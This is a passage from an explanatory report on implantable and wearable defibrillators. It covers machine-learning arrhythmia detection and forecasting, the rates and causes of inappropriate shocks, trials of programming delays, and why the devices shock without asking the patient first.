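Two years later, others had a chance to try at the 2022 TinyML Design Contest, held at a conference on computer-aided chip design. TinyML means machine learning on very small computers, and more than 150 teams entered. According to Jia and colleagues, who organised the contest, the data consisted of more than 38,000 five-second electrogram segments from single-lead ICDs in 90 people. Cardiologists had labelled the rhythms. The teams had to separate VT, VF and ventricular flutter (a very fast and regular ventricular rhythm)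 from five less dangerous rhythms.

The organisers released the recordings of 76 people for training and kept those of the other 14 for the final test. This was sensible, because a model can score well by matching recordings to people in its training data. But 14 people is a small test group, and the number of segments overstates how much data there was. Within an episode, each segment started 0.6 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring segments shared 88% of their signal.

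Every program had to run on the same $10.99 circuit board, with 256 kilobytes of storage and 64 kilobytes of working memory. The slowest acceptable answer took 200 milliseconds. Accuracy counted for up to 100 points, speed for 20 and small size for 20. The accuracy measure combined precision, the share of alarms that were right, with recall, the share of dangerous segments that the program found:

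F₂ = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

This formula gives recall more weight, because a missed VF can kill, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary shock.

The winning team scored 135.43 out of 140, with an F₂ score of 0.972. Its network had only one convolutional layer, followed by two layers of 20 and 10 units. The most accurate entry reached 0.978 but came fourth because it was larger or slower than its rivals.

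The third-placed program counted the peaks in each five-second segment and reported a dangerous rhythm if there were more than 9.215. In practice that means at least ten peaks, or 120 beats a minute, so the program was a rate cut-off whose exact value a computer had chosen. It ran in 0.22 milliseconds and used 11.18 kilobytes. It classified only about half of the SVT segments correctly, because SVT and VT can be equally fast. The most accurate network classified 92% of them correctly.

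That difference suggests that a small network can extract useful information beyond the heart rate. It does not show that the network would beat a modern ICD, which also uses the shape and regularity of the beats. The contest scores compare the teams with one another, not with a commercial device on the same recordings. The scores are also based on single segments, whereas an ICD follows a rhythm over time and rechecks it before giving a shock.

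The contest also left the problem of battery life unsolved. Jia and colleagues write that detection in an ICD should draw only 10 to 100 microamperes, which is 0.03 to 0.3 milliwatts if the battery supplies about 3 volts. The contest board used about 30 milliwatts in operation and 1.5 when idle, and the contest did not score power consumption. A purpose-built chip could use much less power, but the contest did not test one.

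The eight best teams published their code. No ICD that uses it appears to have reached the market.

### Filters for recordings

Machine-learning software already screens the recordings that heart monitors send to clinics. An implanted monitor often reports an arrhythmia when there is only electrical noise or a harmless rhythm, and somebody has to review each alert. Implicity (2026), a company that manages data from heart implants, announced in July that the FDA had cleared its newest filter for these alerts. The filter runs on remote servers and accepts recordings from Abbott, Biotronik, Boston Scientific and Medtronic monitors. It examines the alerts that the manufacturer's own software has not removed.

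Implicity claims up to 76% fewer false alerts, so 76% was its best result. At that rate, a clinic that used to receive 100 false alerts would still receive 24. The company also claims "high sensitivity" for real events, but its announcement gives no number. It expected to start selling this version in the United States within months.

Boston Scientific uses a machine-learning model called BeatLogic for monitors worn outside the body. The company says the model processes more than three billion heartbeats a day, far more than staff could review, and it forwards the cases that need a doctor's attention.

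Neither filter can cause a shock, because the monitors cannot deliver one and a clinician decides on any treatment. The serious error would be for a filter to discard a recording of real VT, because the clinician may never find out that the recording existed.

### Heart-failure alerts

The forecasting most closely tied to the ICD itself is for heart failure, not arrhythmia. The ICD measures heart rate, heart sounds, breathing rate, physical activity and the electrical resistance of the chest around the clock. Boston Scientific's HeartLogic combines these measurements and alerts the doctor when the overall trend worsens. According to Boston Scientific, HeartLogic was the first predictive alert in an implanted device to win FDA approval. It can predict up to 70% of episodes of worsening heart failure, about 34 days in advance.

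The company presents HeartLogic as AI but does not explain which of its numbers a computer learned from data and which ones engineers chose. It also gives no false alarm rate alongside the 70%, so doctors cannot tell how much to trust an alert. Even a correct warning may not help the patient. In the nurse-led trial that HealthDay reported, acting on alerts from another implanted monitor was safe but did not improve outcomes.

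HeartLogic is therefore an alert-only function inside an act-first device, and its warning does not influence the shock.

### Forecasting an arrhythmia

Forecasts of dangerous arrhythmias differ most in how far ahead they extend. Some only estimate who is at risk. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) describes a neural network that used electrocardiograms to flag 2.2% of a Swedish sample as at higher risk. In that group, 7.0% died suddenly each year. The model could help doctors decide who should receive an ICD, but most people it flags would not die suddenly in a given year, and it does not predict the day of a death.

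*Prediction of appropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy using machine learning* (Chiba, Wegner and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict which people with an ICD would need its treatment. The researchers trained it on 514 patients from two Berlin hospital sites, 77 of whom had received appropriate pacing or shocks, and tested it on 220 patients from a third. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.815, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who received appropriate treatment than to one who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

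Most of that performance came from one fact that cardiologists already consider, whether the patient had had short runs of VT that ended by themselves. Adding it raised the AUC in the first group of patients from 0.624 to 0.805, while logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, reached 0.78. When the team used only information from the first 90 days after implantation, the AUC dropped to 0.679. The team calculated that it needed at least 1,697 patients, more than three times as many as it had. No regulator has approved the model, and Chiba and colleagues intend it for research only.

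A Spanish risk score from November 2026 follows changes over months. According to Europa Press' *Los cambios en la señal eléctrica del corazón anticipan las arritmias*, the researchers started from the hypothesis that as heart failure worsens, pressure stretches the walls of the heart and changes how the electrical impulse spreads. In experimental models of heart failure, the local signal became weaker and the ventricles took longer to activate, and these changes accompanied a much higher risk of ventricular fibrillation.

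The team then trained a neural network on remote recordings from 5,089 patients at 50 Spanish hospitals. The network uses signal strength, the duration of ventricular activation and the number of early beats to produce a score from 0 to 100, which changes with each transmission. The score rose in the months before VF in patients who developed it, and stayed fairly stable in the others.

The researchers validated the score in 2,040 patients at seven other centres, whose devices came from a different manufacturer, a demanding test because companies process signals differently. Philenews, a Cypriot news outlet, reports an AUC of 0.787 in the first group and 0.725 in the second. This means that in the second group, the score ranked a patient who developed VF above one who did not in roughly 73 of 100 pairs. This was better than an estimate based on fixed facts such as age and medical history.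 The study did not test whether using the score reduces arrhythmias, shocks or deaths. The researchers envisage automatic alerts that would prompt a doctor to bring forward an appointment or adjust treatment.

Ginder, Li and colleagues, in *Predicting Malignant Ventricular Arrhythmias Using Real-Time Remote Monitoring* (2023), used a shorter window of 30 days. They went back to a trial of ICD patients with heart failure that had investigated something else, the use of blood thinners, and analysed 59,807 transmissions from 2,413 participants. Of these, 151 had received appropriate treatment, nearly always a shock. The team built two models from the data in the 30 days before treatment:

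| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 39% | 91% | 0.72 |
| Neural network | 54% | 96% | 0.90 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model flags, and specificity is the share of uneventful cases that it does not flag. The network found patterns in heart rate, activity and the electrical resistance of the atrial lead that the simpler model had not used, but it still missed almost half of the events.

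The shortest forecasts cover only seconds. *Machine learning for prediction of ventricular arrhythmia episodes from intracardiac electrograms* (Cha, Attia and colleagues, 2024) studied 13,516 people with Biotronik ICDs who had joined a registry between 2010 and 2020. According to Chiba and colleagues, the model could predict ventricular arrhythmias seconds before they began, with an AUC of 0.83. The electrogram therefore seems to change before the dangerous rhythm starts. Unlike a warning weeks ahead, a few seconds' warning leaves no time for a person to decide, so only the implant could act on it.

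Suitable training examples are scarce. *Predicting Ventricular Arrhythmias using Upstream Electrograms from Intracardiac Devices* used recordings from subcutaneous ICDs at two American hospitals. Only 236 of the 10,913 training recordings and 51 of the 3,712 test recordings came from just before an arrhythmia. The researchers therefore trained their network first on a large collection of ordinary electrocardiograms, then adjusted it to predict arrhythmias.

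### Forecasting whether VT will end

A forecast can also begin after the arrhythmia has started. An ICD that could detect early which runs of VT will end by themselves might avoid giving an unnecessary shock. Sau and colleagues looked for a sign of this in the first ten intervals, which last three to four seconds. They studied 69 episodes from 27 patients at a London hospital trust; 36 had ended by themselves and 33 had led to pacing or a shock.

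The intervals varied more in the episodes that ended by themselves, with an average standard deviation of 20.1 milliseconds, compared with 11.5 in the others. A random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, used this standard deviation and five related measurements to classify 77% of episodes correctly, with a plausible range of 67 to 87%.

The published error rates imply that the model classified about 7 of the 33 treated episodes as ones that would end by themselves. An ICD that relied on it would have delayed treatment in those seven. Sau and colleagues accept that the model is not accurate enough to justify withholding therapy in all such cases. They suggest delaying it only for the most variable episodes, particularly when the VT is relatively slow. This seems reasonable, because the ICD would keep monitoring and could still treat the VT if it continued. But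 several episodes came from the same people, so the model may be less accurate in new patients.

### Why most alarms would be false

Most of a model's alarms can be false even if it is right about nearly all uneventful months, because uneventful months are so much more common than months with an arrhythmia that needs treatment. The neural network of Ginder and colleagues had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 96%. If 2% of 30-day periods contained such an arrhythmia, a figure chosen for illustration and not taken from their study, about 78% of the network's alarms would be false.

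Out of 10,000 such periods, 200 contain an event. The network flags 108 of them and misses 92. It also raises an alarm in 4% of the 9,800 uneventful periods, which makes 392 false alarms. In total there are 500 alarms, and 108 of them are true:

(0.54 × 0.02) ÷ (0.54 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.98) = 0.216, or about 22%

The result depends heavily on how common the event is:

| Periods with an event | True alarms per 10,000 periods | False alarms per 10,000 periods | Share of alarms that are true |
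| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 27 | 398 | 6% |
| 1% | 54 | 396 | 12% |
| 2% | 108 | 392 | 22% |
| 5% | 270 | 380 | 42% |

For half of the alarms to be true at 2%, specificity would have to rise from 96% to about 98.9%.

The absence of an alarm is not very reassuring either. Of the 9,500 periods without an alarm, 92 (about 1%) still contain an event. That is half the 2% risk without the forecast, but nobody would switch off an ICD on that basis.

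The Berlin model shows the same effect in real patients. In its test group, 23% of patients had received appropriate treatment, as had 48% of those the model flagged. If an event occurred in only 2% of cases, about 6% of the model's alarms would be true at the same sensitivity (78%) and specificity (74%). A figure from a high-risk hospital population is therefore a poor guide to how a model would perform in everyone with an ICD.

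Frequent forecasts make the problem worse. An implant that checked every ten seconds for signs of an imminent arrhythmia would make 8,640 forecasts a day and, even with a specificity of 99.9%, raise roughly nine false alarms. Engineers could reduce these by requiring several alarms in a row, but a forecast made only seconds ahead leaves little time for that.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the response each alarm triggers. A phone call after each of the 500 alarms might be worthwhile, but a drug with serious side effects probably would not be. A shock would make no sense because there is no arrhythmia to end.

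### What treatment on a forecast hides

After an ICD treats a rhythm it has detected, a clinician can check the stored electrogram to see whether the rhythm was VT. But if a device treats an arrhythmia it has predicted and the heart stays in its normal rhythm, the clinician cannot tell from the electrogram whether the treatment prevented the arrhythmia or none was coming.

Counting the arrhythmias that still occur does not show how many the treatment prevented, because the hospital's records don't show how many alarms were true. Suppose doctors treat after all 500 alarms in the example, and 54 arrhythmias follow. If 108 alarms were true, the treatment prevented half of the arrhythmias, but if the model performed worse in these patients and only 54 alarms were true, the treatment prevented none.

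A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. Doctors would treat patients after a randomly chosen half of the alarms and only record what happened after the rest. With 250 alarms in each group, about 54 arrhythmias should follow in the untreated group if the forecast is as good as its makers believe, and any reduction in the treated group would be due to the treatment. The ICD's ordinary detection would still protect everyone. Without an untreated group, the problem would also carry over into later versions of the model. A network retrained on treated patients could learn that its warning signs are usually followed by a month without arrhythmias, and begin to raise fewer alarms when they appear.

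Existing studies have a milder form of this problem, because many count a treatment by the ICD as the event. Sau and colleagues classed a VT as sustained if the device had paced or shocked it, but some of those episodes might have ended without treatment a few seconds later. The device's settings may have influenced these labels, because the lowest treatment zone typically started at 160 beats a minute in patients whose VT led to treatment, compared with 185 in those whose VT ended by itself. Chiba and colleagues warn that changing the detection settings can change how often an ICD treats without changing the patient's underlying risk. A model trained on such data predicts partly what the heart will do and partly how a clinician has programmed the device. The Spanish score should be less affected, because it predicts VF, which seldom ends without a shock.

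## How often does the device treat wrongly, and what does that cost?

In recent studies, roughly 3 to 7% of people with an ICD received an inappropriate shock in the first year. Failures to treat a dangerous rhythm appear to be much rarer, but they are harder to count. In randomised trials, setting ICDs to wait longer before acting prevented much of the unneeded treatment without a measurable increase in fainting or deaths.

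An ICD can treat when there is no danger (inappropriate therapy) or fail to treat a dangerous VT or VF (missed therapy). Reducing one error tends to increase the other. For example, Crea, Cocuzza and colleagues warn in *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* (2025) that stricter discriminators can make an ICD withhold treatment the patient needs.

Treating a VT that would have ended by itself still counts as appropriate, although *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* calls it "unnecessary". Counting appropriate shocks therefore overstates the number of lives saved.

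### Inappropriate shocks by device and period

The newest figures are for the ICD with a lead under the breastbone. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (Boersma, Amin and colleagues, 2026) covers 706 people with Medtronic's Aurora. Within a year, 7.1% had received at least one inappropriate shock, more than the 5.9% who had received an appropriate one. In the trial before the device's approval, the rate of inappropriate shocks was 9.8%. Boersma and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to new software that helps the device ignore P waves, the small signals of the atria. Medtronic runs the registry that supplied the data, but an independent committee judged each treatment.

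The lowest rates for the subcutaneous ICD come from the UNTOUCHED trial, which Boston Scientific funded. It followed 1,111 people with weak hearts who received the device between 2015 and 2018. Within a year, 3.1% had an inappropriate shock. The rate was 2.4% with the newest model, which has an extra filter to reduce double counting.

With modern programming, about 7% of ICD patients receive an inappropriate shock over four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. In *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation*, Huntelaar, van der Lingen and colleagues (2026) report a similar rate within just two years at an Amsterdam hospital, where 12 of 178 patients received an inappropriate shock.

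Most older studies found higher rates. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* lists several, which appear here below the two newer ones:

| Study | Type of ICD | People with an inappropriate shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora registry, implants from 2023 to 2025 | Under the breastbone | 7.1% within 1 year |
| UNTOUCHED, implants from 2015 to 2018 | Subcutaneous | 3.1% within 1 year, 4.1% within 18 months |
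| EFFORTLESS, from 2009 | Subcutaneous | 8.7% within 1 year, 16.9% within 5 years |
| MADIT-II, from 1997 | Transvenous | 13% within 2 years |
| A study of 1,544 people, from 1996 | Transvenous | 18% within 5 years |

These figures do not show which type of ICD is best, because the studies differed in their patients and programming. The PRAETORIAN trial allows a fairer comparison because it randomly assigned people to a subcutaneous or a transvenous ICD. *Long-Term Complications* gives a rate of about 15% at five years for both types. The trial's published four-year rates were lower, at 9.7% for the subcutaneous type and 7.3% for the transvenous type. The difference between the two types could be due to chance.

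Children and teenagers have more inappropriate shocks than adults. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a study covering 14 years, 22% of patients had at least one. Exercise can raise a healthy young heart's rate into the range the device treats, and leads can fracture. The rate of inappropriate shocks fell quickly after doctors raised the treatment thresholds and lengthened the detection time in 2013 and 2014. A Swedish national study, *Outcomes for patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator at <19 years of age*, shows a similar trend, with inappropriate shocks in 21% of all patients but 11% of those who received their ICD after 2010. However, the later group had also had less time to experience one.

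### What sets off the wrong treatment

The main cause of inappropriate therapy depends on where the lead is. With a transvenous ICD, it is usually a fast rhythm from the atria. In MADIT-II, atrial fibrillation and other SVTs caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. *Risk prediction of inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy using machine learning* (Tateishi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2023) found inappropriate therapy in 25 of 182 patients at one Japanese hospital. The cause was atrial fibrillation in 16, another SVT in 6, and a normal but fast heartbeat in 3. All but two of the 25 had a history of atrial arrhythmia. The researchers excluded patients whose inappropriate therapy came from lead noise, so these numbers understate the role of damaged leads.

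In UNTOUCHED, by contrast, none of the shocks from subcutaneous ICDs happened because the device mistook an SVT for VT. Of the 45 people who received inappropriate shocks, 18 received them because the device counted T waves as heartbeats, and 16 because it picked up signals from outside the heart.

With the Aurora, signals from outside the heart caused 30 of the 74 episodes with inappropriate shocks. P waves caused 23 and SVTs caused 19. Double counting of T waves, the main problem for the subcutaneous ICD, occurred only once.

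### Missed VT and VF

Most of the evidence on missed therapy concerns VT too slow for the device's lowest treatment zone. The device is working as the clinician programmed it, but the patient may still need help.

*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 people whose ICDs treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 1.9% had symptoms from an untreated ventricular arrhythmia between 170 and 220, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the programming. This is reassuring, but with no such deaths among 500 people, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.6%.

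UNTOUCHED describes a woman who developed VT at about 200 beats a minute while exercising. The first shock slowed the VT to just below the device's treatment zone but did not end it, so the device stopped treating it. She felt light-headed but did not faint, and the VT ended by itself.

Missed VF is harder to measure, because VF that the device never detects may leave no recording, and doctors do not check the device after every death. High success rates for shocks do not show how often VF is missed. In the Aurora registry, shocks ended all 61 separate episodes of VT or VF in Boersma and colleagues' analysis of shock success, but that analysis included only episodes that triggered a shock. Missed VF is probably rare, since ICDs clearly reduced deaths in several of the classic trials, but nobody has a reliable rate.

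### Trials of waiting longer

MADIT-RIT tested whether doctors could prevent inappropriate therapy by changing only the programming. Investigators led by Arthur Moss randomly assigned 1,500 people to one of three programmes. All had a primary-prevention ICD made by Boston Scientific, which funded the trial.

The conventional programme treated rhythms from 170 beats a minute almost immediately. The high-rate programme ignored everything below 200. The delayed programme also started at 170 but waited much longer, especially at lower rates. Over an average of 1.4 years, the results were:

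| Programme | Wait before treatment | People | Inappropriate therapy | Appropriate therapy | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199, 1 second from 200 | 514 | 105 (20%) | 114 (22%) | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 2.5 seconds from 200 | 500 | 21 (4%) | 45 (9%) | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 60 seconds at 170 to 199, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, 2.5 seconds from 250 | 486 | 26 (5%) | 27 (6%) | 24 (4.9%) |

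The two new programmes, high-rate and delayed, each reduced inappropriate therapy by about three quarters or more. The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 with high-rate programming, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 0.85. It was 0.56 with delayed programming, but the plausible range of 0.30 to 1.02 just includes 1, which means no difference.

The fall in appropriate therapy may be the most important result. Only 6% of patients in the delayed group received appropriate therapy, compared with 22% in the conventional group, even though the delayed programme still covered every rate from 170 upwards. This is most likely because many VTs ended on their own during the wait. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) draws the same conclusion about slower VTs. It also calls the results hypothesis-generating and questions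 whether every patient needs ATP.

ADVANCE III tested a much smaller change in 1,902 people with Medtronic ICDs. Half of the devices required 18 of 24 heartbeat intervals to be short before treating, and the rest required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the longer count adds only 3.6 seconds, but it reduced the number of treatments by 37% (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026, *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*). Inappropriate shocks also fell, while deaths and fainting from arrhythmia did not differ significantly.

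De Sensi and colleagues also describe PREPARE, an earlier study in which 9% of people whose devices had longer detection times and less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of those with older programming. That comparison is weaker because the group with older programming came from earlier studies.

In *AHA*, a news report on MADIT-RIT, Stuart quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that this would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias", but expected more patients to survive overall.

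Current programming guidance largely follows these trials. For people with no history of VT, Stiles and colleagues recommend settings that include the longer count from ADVANCE III for Medtronic devices. Their two options for Boston Scientific devices correspond to MADIT-RIT's high-rate programme and a version of its delayed programme without the 60-second wait. The Japanese registry study *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator* describes similar advice after MADIT-RIT, which was to treat from 200 to 250 beats a minute and, from 170, either to wait 60 seconds or only to monitor. That advice kept ATP, despite the American College of Cardiology's doubts.

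These settings are less suitable for someone with a known slow VT. If a patient has fainted from VT at 165 beats a minute, an ICD that starts treating at 200 will not help when the VT returns.

Many people received their ICD before the trials and still had the old settings afterwards. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* describes a hospital that applied higher heart-rate thresholds and longer detection times to both new and existing primary-prevention devices. Inappropriate therapy was less common than in an earlier group of patients, while rates of fainting, emergency visits and death were similar.

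### Blood flow as a second opinion

Waiting longer helps less when the false signal persists, as it can with a broken lead. A blood-flow sensor could help then, because ventricular fibrillation stops the heart from pumping but electrical noise does not.

In *Quantification of Electromechanical Coupling to Prevent Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (2019), Keene, Shun-Shin and colleagues tested this in 50 people whose doctors started ventricular fibrillation (VF) during implantation to check the device. Laser sensors on a finger and the chest shone light into the skin and detected moving red blood cells from the change in the light's wavelength.

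Earlier methods measured the average blood flow or the height of its pulses, but a patient's movement can imitate a pulse. The new method checks whether blood flow rises and falls in time with the heartbeats on the electrogram. If it doesn't, the software tries the signal from another electrode in case the main lead is broken. It also tries leaving out some of the detected beats in case the device is counting each heartbeat twice. If any version matches the blood flow, the heart is probably pumping.

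The researchers analysed 393 six-second stretches of ventricular fibrillation and 393 of normal rhythm. The new method separated them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for average flow and 0.86 for pulse height. It still made no errors when the researchers replaced the normal electrogram with noise from a real broken lead, or when they added a false beat after each real one. With the broken-lead signal, average flow was right in only 26 of the 50 people, and pulse height in 31.

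The method looks promising, but it is far from ready to overrule an ICD. It made no errors in 50 people, but it could still miss VF in about 6% of patients. The patients lay sedated or anaesthetised, the sensors were outside the body, and a computer analysed the recordings afterwards. The method raised no false alarms when twelve healthy volunteers ran on a treadmill, but nobody tested it on VF in a moving person. The study also did not include VT, in which some blood may still flow even though the patient needs treatment.

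### Pain, fear and trauma

A shock is painful, and patients often compare it to a kick in the chest. A person with a broken lead or an SVT may receive several in a row while fully awake.

Crea and colleagues describe shocks as highly distressing and often traumatic. People may relive a traumatic event, stay constantly on guard, or avoid the place or activity in which it happened. Some ICD patients also feel phantom shocks, which seem real although the device has recorded no treatment. Estimates of how many patients feel them range from 2% to 25.5%.

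The study by Huntelaar and colleagues suggests that most people adapt. They measured anxiety, depression and fear of shocks in 178 people over two years. All three declined on average, and neither shocks nor complications predicted distress at the end of the study. The best predictors were symptoms of depression and anxiety before the implantation. About a third of the patients had symptoms of depression at that point, and about a third had symptoms of anxiety.

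This does not show that inappropriate shocks are harmless. Only 15 people received inappropriate therapy, and 3 of them had only ATP rather than a shock. Fear scores rose after a treatment, although the increase could be due to chance. On a scale from 10 to 50, the median score was 11 at the start and 10 at the end, so a typical patient reported almost no fear. A severe reaction in a few people would hardly change the median. The questionnaires also did not measure trauma symptoms directly.

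There is some evidence that avoiding treatment improves daily life. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* cites a further analysis of MADIT-RIT in which people with high-rate programming had a better quality of life.

### Do shocks cause deaths?

In MADIT-II, people who received an inappropriate shock were about twice as likely to die as those who did not. Cardiologists disagree about whether the shocks contribute to these deaths or mainly occur in people who were already sicker.

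*Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation* argues that shocks do harm because they can weaken the heart muscle, trigger new arrhythmias and lead to blood clots. The increased risk also seems too large for pain and stress alone to explain.

The usual cause of an inappropriate transvenous shock is atrial fibrillation, which is more common in people with advanced heart disease. A broken lead can also cause shocks, and a lead can break in a patient whose heart disease is stable. Crea and colleagues cite a study in which people with several shocks due to atrial fibrillation had a worse prognosis, but people with shocks from lead failure did not. If the shocks themselves were the main cause, both groups should have done worse.

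MADIT-RIT is the best evidence that unnecessary treatment can itself raise the risk of death. Random assignment made the three groups about equally sick, but fewer people died with high-rate programming. However, the trial compared ways of programming the device, so it can't isolate the effect of shocks. Much of the treatment that the new programmes prevented was antitachycardia pacing (ATP), which is why the American College of Cardiology suspects that pacing can also do harm.

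Chance probably made the reduction in deaths look larger than it was. Compared with the conventional group, the high-rate group had 84 fewer people with inappropriate therapy, 69 fewer with appropriate therapy and 18 fewer deaths. Even if no one was counted under both kinds of therapy, only 153 fewer people were treated, so avoiding treatment would have had to prevent about one death for every eight or nine of them. That rate seems implausibly high for treatment that was often only a few seconds of pacing. ADVANCE III, which also reduced treatment, found no clear difference in deaths. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues reanalysed the MADIT-RIT data in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* because the reason for the fall in deaths was still unclear.

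The evidence suggests that underlying illness explains much of the link between inappropriate shocks and death. The shocks may still cause some deaths, but nobody knows how many.

### When a shock is worth the risk

How sure should an ICD be before it shocks? Let B be the harm that a needed shock averts, C the harm of an unneeded shock, and p the probability that the rhythm is lethal. If the only choice is to shock now or never, the shock is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

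p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If an unneeded shock does one hundredth of the harm that a needed one averts, a shock is worthwhile when the chance that the episode is lethal is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Suppose the device can't distinguish between 1,000 episodes, 20 of which are lethal. Shocking all of them averts 20 × 100 = 2,000 units of harm and causes 980, so it is worthwhile. If only 5 are lethal, it averts 500 units and causes 995, so it does more harm than good.

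The answer depends on how often unneeded shocks kill, which is disputed. If one in a hundred were fatal, the deaths alone would make C about one hundredth of B, and pain and fear would raise the threshold further. If unneeded shocks almost never kill, C could be much smaller.

A threshold of 1% seems to conflict with Wilkoff's advice to wait for certainty. But an ICD has a third option, which is to keep watching for a few seconds and then shock if the rhythm continues. This helps when a harmless episode is likely to end, or the device is likely to recognise it, during the wait. Let q be the probability of that, and L the share of a needed shock's benefit that the delay destroys. Waiting is better when:

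(1 − p) × q × C > p × L × B

Suppose again that C is one hundredth of B, and that a short wait would prevent 80% of the unneeded shocks. These numbers are only illustrative. Waiting is then better as long as the lost benefit stays below these limits:

| Probability that the rhythm is lethal | Largest acceptable loss of benefit |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 39% |
| 10% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.09% |

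A probability of 10% is far above the 1% threshold for an immediate shock, but waiting is still better unless it removes more than 7.2% of the benefit. A delay of a few seconds probably reduces the benefit by much less than that, although the patient may faint and be injured in a fall. At 90%, even a very small loss of benefit outweighs the few unneeded shocks that waiting would prevent. The delayed programme in MADIT-RIT followed the same pattern. It waited 60 seconds before treating the slowest rhythms in its range, but only 2.5 seconds at 250 beats a minute or faster, where VF is much more likely.

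## Why does the device not ask first?

An ICD shocks without asking because ventricular fibrillation (VF) makes a person unconscious, and so unable to answer, within seconds. That is a good reason to act first in VF but a weaker one in ventricular tachycardia (VT), when many patients are awake, some of them for minutes. Wearable defibrillators let the wearer stop a shock, but a response mainly shows that the wearer is conscious, not whether they want treatment.

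### The argument from lack of time

By the time an ICD has detected VF, the patient is usually close to blacking out. If the device asked then, the patient would have a few seconds at most to notice the question, understand it and respond.

Nobody else can reliably answer for the patient. About half of cardiac arrests happen without a witness, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for the Jewel, a wearable defibrillator. Even a relative in the same room could not tell whether the device had identified the rhythm correctly.

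Asking before the arrhythmia starts would not solve the problem either. *Design of the DETECT project*, which describes a wristband that would call emergency services after a cardiac arrest, notes that VT and VF typically come on suddenly. Forecasts made weeks ahead are too unreliable to replace a decision made on the day.

A delay of minutes lowers the chance of rescue, which is part of the usual argument for not asking first, but an extra half minute probably has little effect. Wearable defibrillators shock about half a minute later than ICDs and still work well. *The Role of the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator In Contemporary Clinical Practice* (Zishiri and Chung, 2011) describes a US study of 3,569 wearers in which the first shock ended all 76 episodes of VT or VF in unconscious patients. Patients survived 89.5% of these events. However, a patient who faints during the wait may be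 injured, and in two of the deaths after an initially successful shock, a fall had disrupted the vest's signal.

These results don't show that a wearable saves as many lives as an ICD would. The VEST trial randomly assigned people to a wearable defibrillator or ordinary care after a heart attack and did not find a significant reduction in sudden deaths. Many participants often didn't wear the device, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of the delay itself.

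The better argument against asking during ventricular fibrillation is that the patient could not reply and the device would have to shock anyway.

### How a wearable defibrillator asks

The LifeVest, made by the US company ZOLL, has the longest record of any wearable defibrillator. Doctors prescribe it for people whose risk may be temporary, or who cannot have or do not want an ICD. Electrodes in the vest record the heartbeat through the skin, and a monitor at the waist holds the battery and the response buttons.

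Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, and Reek, Burri and colleagues, in *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, describe the sequence:

1. The device recognises a fast rhythm in 5 to 6 seconds and spends another 10 confirming it.
2. It vibrates against the skin and then sounds a siren, which becomes louder.
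3. A recorded voice tells the patient to press the response buttons to delay treatment.
4. If the patient does not respond, the electrodes release a gel that protects the skin, the voice warns bystanders not to touch the patient, and the device shocks.

The median time from the start of the arrhythmia to the shock is about 45 seconds. *Therapy optimization in patients with heart failure* lists five real cases where the shock came after 46 to 63 seconds for VF and 69 seconds for a VT at 180 beats a minute. Doctors can choose a longer delay, particularly for VT, for which Reek and colleagues give a range of 60 to 180 seconds. Doctors can also add up to 30 seconds at night, presumably because a sleeping patient needs time to wake up and find the buttons.

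The two buttons are on opposite sides of the monitor, which makes it hard to press both by accident. On the version that Reek and colleagues describe, the patient must keep holding them. A patient who faints lets go, and the sequence continues towards a shock. On the newer Model 5100, the patient presses and releases both buttons, according to ZOLL's *Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator Model 5100 Patient Manual* (2022). On both versions, pressing the buttons only delays the sequence, because the alarms return if the device still detects the arrhythmia.

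The LifeVest also uses the patient's answer to classify the rhythm. Its software combines heart rate, beat shape, signal quality and button use into a single confidence score, so pressing the buttons counts as evidence that the rhythm may not be dangerous.

### What a missing answer means

Zishiri and Chung call the response a "test of consciousness", and the Arizona Department of Health Services explains the alarms to emergency crews in similar terms. If nobody presses the buttons, the device proceeds as though the patient were unconscious.

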